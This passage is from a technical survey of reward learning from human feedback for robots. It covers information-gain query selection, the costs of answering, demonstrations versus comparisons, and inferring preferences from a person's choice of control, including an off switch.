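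The few studies with real people, such as QuickLAP's driving study, are small or cover only part of the problem. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) asked participants to type corrections for a robot, then combined their words with demonstrations on a physical robot arm. The method learned the intended reward by the end of the corrections, while rival methods got worse as they picked up irrelevant features. However, experts supplied the demonstrations, and the researchers told participants which preference to teach, such as keeping coffee away from electronics.

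*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) studied only ratings, but it compared eight real raters with simulated ones. Policies trained on the real ratings did only slightly worse than those trained on simulated ratings. But people often gave different ratings to trajectories with similar returns, which a simulated rater would rarely do. More ratings would average out these differences if they were random. But if they came from something the raters noticed and the true reward left out, it would probably affect the same people's comparisons and demonstrations too.

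To test whether people's errors are independent across kinds of feedback, a researcher could give them a known reward to pursue, as Ghosal and colleagues did to estimate β, and collect several kinds of feedback from each person. If people who overrate a bad route also tend to demonstrate it, their errors are not independent, and a learner that multiplies the likelihoods will be too confident.

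## Choosing which feedback to ask for, and what the person's own choice reveals

A robot that can learn from several kinds of feedback has to decide which kind to ask for next. Every answer updates the same posterior, so the robot can compare kinds of feedback by expected information gain, which helped to choose pairs of routes and pairs of written rewards in earlier examples.

### Comparing questions in bits

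The expected information gain of a question is

gain = H(answer) − average over r of H(answer | r),

where H is entropy in bits. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, describe the first term as the robot's uncertainty about the answer and the second as the person's own uncertainty when answering.

The table shows where the earlier figures of 0.22 bits for "D or S?" and 0.14 bits for "D or N?" come from, assuming equal priors and β = 1.

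| | "D or S?" | "D or N?" |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of D under Speed | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Chance of D under Care | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Chance of D under Quiet | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Robot's uncertainty | 0.953 | 0.983 |
| Person's average uncertainty | 0.736 | 0.840 |
| Expected gain | 0.217 | 0.143 |

The robot is slightly less sure how the owner will answer "D or N?" than "D or S?", but more of that uncertainty comes from the owner's mistakes, so "D or S?" is the better question.

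The robot could also ask the owner to choose among all three routes, which is the closest this example comes to a demonstration. Whether this works better than the best comparison, S against N, depends on how reliable the owner is.

| β | Best comparison | Free choice of route |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.045 bits | 0.039 bits |
| 1 | 0.35 bits | 0.37 bits |
| 3 | 0.82 bits | 1.29 bits |

Ghosal and colleagues found the same reversal in their grid worlds, even when the simulated person was equally reliable at every kind of feedback. A careless person giving a demonstration has many uninformative options, which a well-chosen comparison leaves out.

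### Subtracting the cost of an answer

Answering also takes the owner's time. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's expected gain and ask the question with the highest result. The robot stops asking when even the highest result is negative. Suppose the penalty is 0.10 bits for a comparison and 0.15 for a free choice. With β = 1, S against N then scores 0.25, ahead of the free choice at 0.22, which ranked first before the penalties. "D or S?" scores 0.12 and "D or N?" scores 0.04.

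Subtracting the time a query takes from the information it provides requires deciding how many bits a second is worth. *Beyond Labels* (2026) avoids this by maximising the bits gained per second, but that ratio is never negative, so it can't be used to decide when the robot should stop asking.

Another way to set the exchange rate is to measure the gain in reward. Before any question, the robot's best plan is the detour, with an average reward of 0.667. If it can first ask "D or S?" and change its plan when the owner picks S, the average rises by 0.075. For "D or N?" the rise is 0.064. "D or S?" provides 52% more information, but its gain in reward is only 16% larger because some of what it reveals doesn't affect the robot's plan. A gain of 0.075 may not justify interrupting someone for a single trip, but it probably would if the answer applied to a thousand trips.

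### Demonstrations first, comparisons later

Jeon and colleagues tested the choice between demonstrations and comparisons in eight grid worlds, four for learning and four for testing. Milli describes the same experiment. Each grid had 25 × 25 coloured cells, and the reward was a weighted sum of the amounts of red, green and blue. In each of ten rounds, the learner asked for either a demonstration or a comparison, whichever it expected to leave the smaller set of possible rewards. The researchers averaged the results over 50 true rewards.

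Demonstrations were most useful in the early rounds but soon added little, while comparisons narrowed down the possible rewards further but more slowly. A learner that could use both ended with lower regret than one limited to demonstrations, and reached that level in fewer rounds than one limited to comparisons. The setup favoured demonstrations, because the simulated people never made mistakes and the selection rule judged a demonstration by its average result but a comparison by its worst.

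Earlier methods had fixed this same order in advance. *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* gives a theoretical argument for it. A demonstration given unprompted carries the same information whenever it arrives, but a robot that has already seen it can ask better questions, so starting with the demonstration should never be worse. The proof is sound for one question, but for several it assumes that the robot asks the best possible sequence. A robot that plans only one question ahead may not find that sequence.

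In that paper's simulations, one demonstration and ten comparisons taught the robot as much as 20 to 35 comparisons alone, depending on the task. Three demonstrations were worse than one on a robot-arm task where good demonstrations are hard to give. The team then asked 15 people to train a real arm both with five demonstrations and with one demonstration plus 15 comparisons. Participants judged that the second method produced the better robot and said they would rather use it again (p < 0.05 for both). They didn't find it significantly easier, perhaps because the robot took about 45 seconds to generate each comparison.

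In *INQUIRE*, Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues (2023) let the learner choose among demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and yes-or-no ratings. In every task that allowed demonstrations, the learner asked for one first and then mostly for comparisons. In the task without them, it asked for 14 to 18 corrections before switching to comparisons. On average it learned better than a method that always collected three demonstrations before any comparisons. Its advantage was clearest when every question had to start from the same situation, where a second demonstration would largely repeat the first.

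When Fitzgerald and colleagues assigned costs of 20 to a demonstration, 15 to a correction, 10 to a comparison and 5 to a rating, the learner asked for more ratings. But the method divides information by the logarithm of the cost, so a demonstration that costs four times as much as a rating has to provide only 1.9 times as much information to score equally. The costs were also illustrative, and the teachers were simulated and highly reliable.

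Starting with demonstrations may be wrong for less reliable people. Ghosal and colleagues argue that it is not a safe rule, because comparisons can be more informative from the first question. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about when to use a demonstration that the robot will get anyway, not whether to ask for one. In Ghosal and colleagues' seven-person study, the learner chose between the two kinds of feedback significantly better when it used measured reliability levels than when it assumed β = 1 for both. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* adds that people get tired, so the best kind of feedback may change during a session.

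### What the effort looks like in people

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses comparisons to correct what a robot learns from flawed demonstrations. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may keep it away from a laptop but forget to keep it away from people. The robot looks for features that the demonstrations handled inconsistently, which suggests the person neglected them. It discards what it inferred about those features, keeps what it learned about the rest, and chooses comparisons by expected information gain. Since most of its remaining uncertainty is about the neglected features, the comparisons focus on them. The robot also tells the person which feature to look at.

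In simulation, discarding the misleading evidence raised the reward after five questions by 13% compared with using the demonstrations unchanged. Twelve people then answered ten comparisons per task. Both the corrected starting point and the explanations led to better learned rewards (p < 0.001 for each), and the explanations also reduced the workload people reported. The researchers specified which features had been neglected, so the study didn't test whether the robot could identify them.

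In simulation, when only one feature needed attention, the benefit of the explanations peaked after a few questions and then declined, because answers about distance from people don't show how to trade that distance off against anything else. One participant similarly complained that they weren't sure how much priority to give the feature.

Merker and colleagues compared the workload of answering comparisons with that of guiding a robot by hand, using data from twelve other people in an earlier study. Physical demand scored 3.8 for comparisons and 31.7 for demonstrations (p = 0.002). Overall workload scored 17.4 for comparisons and 24.2 for demonstrations, but this difference was not significant, and most of it disappeared when physical demand was excluded. There is therefore little evidence that comparisons take less thought.

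Other kinds of feedback take a less predictable amount of effort. In *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), people took longer to judge a list than a pair, but no longer per option. A list may therefore be a good use of a person's time if it reveals more than a pair does. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), a study of assistive robots for people with paralysis, participants' comments ranged from 4 to 226 words, so a designer can't assume that every comment takes the same effort.

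*LILO* (2025) presents a method that searches for good designs using a person's comments. It found that one message could outperform as many as 8 to 16 comparisons, with the greatest advantage at the start of the search. The paper cautions that the effort of writing a message is hard to equate with that of making comparisons.

### When the person chooses how to respond

So far the robot has decided what to ask. But a person standing next to a robot may be able to switch it off, push it or speak to it, and which of these they choose is also evidence of what they want. Jeon and colleagues model the person as first choosing a kind of feedback and then choosing an option within that kind.

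Let C₁, …, Cₙ be the choice sets for the available kinds. For each one, E[r(ξ) | Cᵢ] is the average reward the person can expect after using it, given how reliably they choose within it. The probability of picking kind i is

P(Cᵢ | r) = exp(β₀ · E[r(ξ) | Cᵢ]) / Σ exp(β₀ · E[r(ξ) | Cⱼ]),

where the sum runs over every available kind j. The coefficient β₀ measures how well the person chooses among kinds of feedback. The probability of a particular response c from kind i is then P(Cᵢ | r) · P(c | r, Cᵢ).

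Suppose the robot sets off over the rug and the owner switches it off, which counts as the robot staying still. If the off switch is the only control, the owner has chosen N over S. If the owner could also have pushed the robot onto the detour, they have also chosen N over D. In both cases, the owner could have left the robot alone. The table shows the posterior for each case, with every coefficient equal to 1.

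| Available controls | Speed | Care | Quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch only | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Off switch or push | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.72 |

An owner who only wanted to protect the rug would probably have pushed the robot. Switching it off instead suggests they want it to stay still.

Jeon and colleagues tested the two-stage model in a grid world with a goal and some lava, where a simulated person could correct the robot or switch it off. In one layout, every possible correction led through lava, so the person switched the robot off. A robot that considered the rejected corrections became more confident that lava is bad. In another layout, the person corrected the robot instead, and the unused off switch showed that reaching the goal mattered. In both layouts, the two-stage model led to lower regret in new environments, and its advantage grew as the person chose more carefully between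 correcting the robot and switching it off.

The model can mislead a robot when people don't weigh up the kinds of feedback. If the owner in the rug example reaches for a control at random, β₀ is 0 and the first row of the table is correct even when a push is possible. A robot that assumes β₀ = 1 would still use the second row and halve its estimate for Care. Jeon and colleagues measured this over 50 random rewards and found high regret when the robot wrongly assumed that people weigh up the kinds of feedback. When people did weigh them up to at least a moderate degree, a wrong value of β₀ distorted the posterior very little. Jeon and colleagues recommend dropping the assumption for people who seem to choose poorly between kinds of feedback.

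Effort matters too, since an off switch is often the easiest control to reach. Milli notes that the model could include effort. If pushing the robot takes the owner 1 point of effort, the posterior for Care in the second row rises from 0.21 to 0.29, because the owner now has another reason not to push.

All of these people were simulated. Real people may adapt their feedback to the learner, since the teachers in the game by Sumers and colleagues moved from descriptions to evaluations as the learner improved. But in *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations*, a review of how people correct image-labelling systems, Sporring (2026) says that what people's choice of corrections reveals still needs to be tested. Sporring also warns that a model can predict a teacher's responses without identifying the teacher's intentions. Until this has been tested with real people, a robot should treat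 a person's choice of control as a weak clue.

### Which kind to ask for

A demonstration is a good way to start if the person can perform the task well. One is often enough, since extra demonstrations made results worse on the difficult robot-arm task and added little when they began from the same starting point, so any further ones should begin somewhere new. A longer record of the person's behaviour is more useful when luck affects the outcome, because it can show which risks they accept, such as whether the owner takes a slippery detour.

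Comparisons suit people who struggle with the controls, as the participants in Ghosal and colleagues' study did. They are also better later on, when the robot has a rough estimate of what the person wants and a few specific uncertainties remain. Merker and colleagues' result supports naming the uncertain feature at first, then asking people to weigh all the features together.

Asking for a written reward makes sense when a designer can run it and watch what happens. Ratner and colleagues' results support asking for a separate reward for each environment, especially when each environment contains only some of the relevant features.

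A sentence from the person is most useful at the beginning, as the *LILO* result suggests, or when the important thing isn't present, like Alice's lava. After the first few messages, the robot should go back to showing options, because people may start to repeat themselves, as the customers did in Lin and colleagues' flight-booking games.
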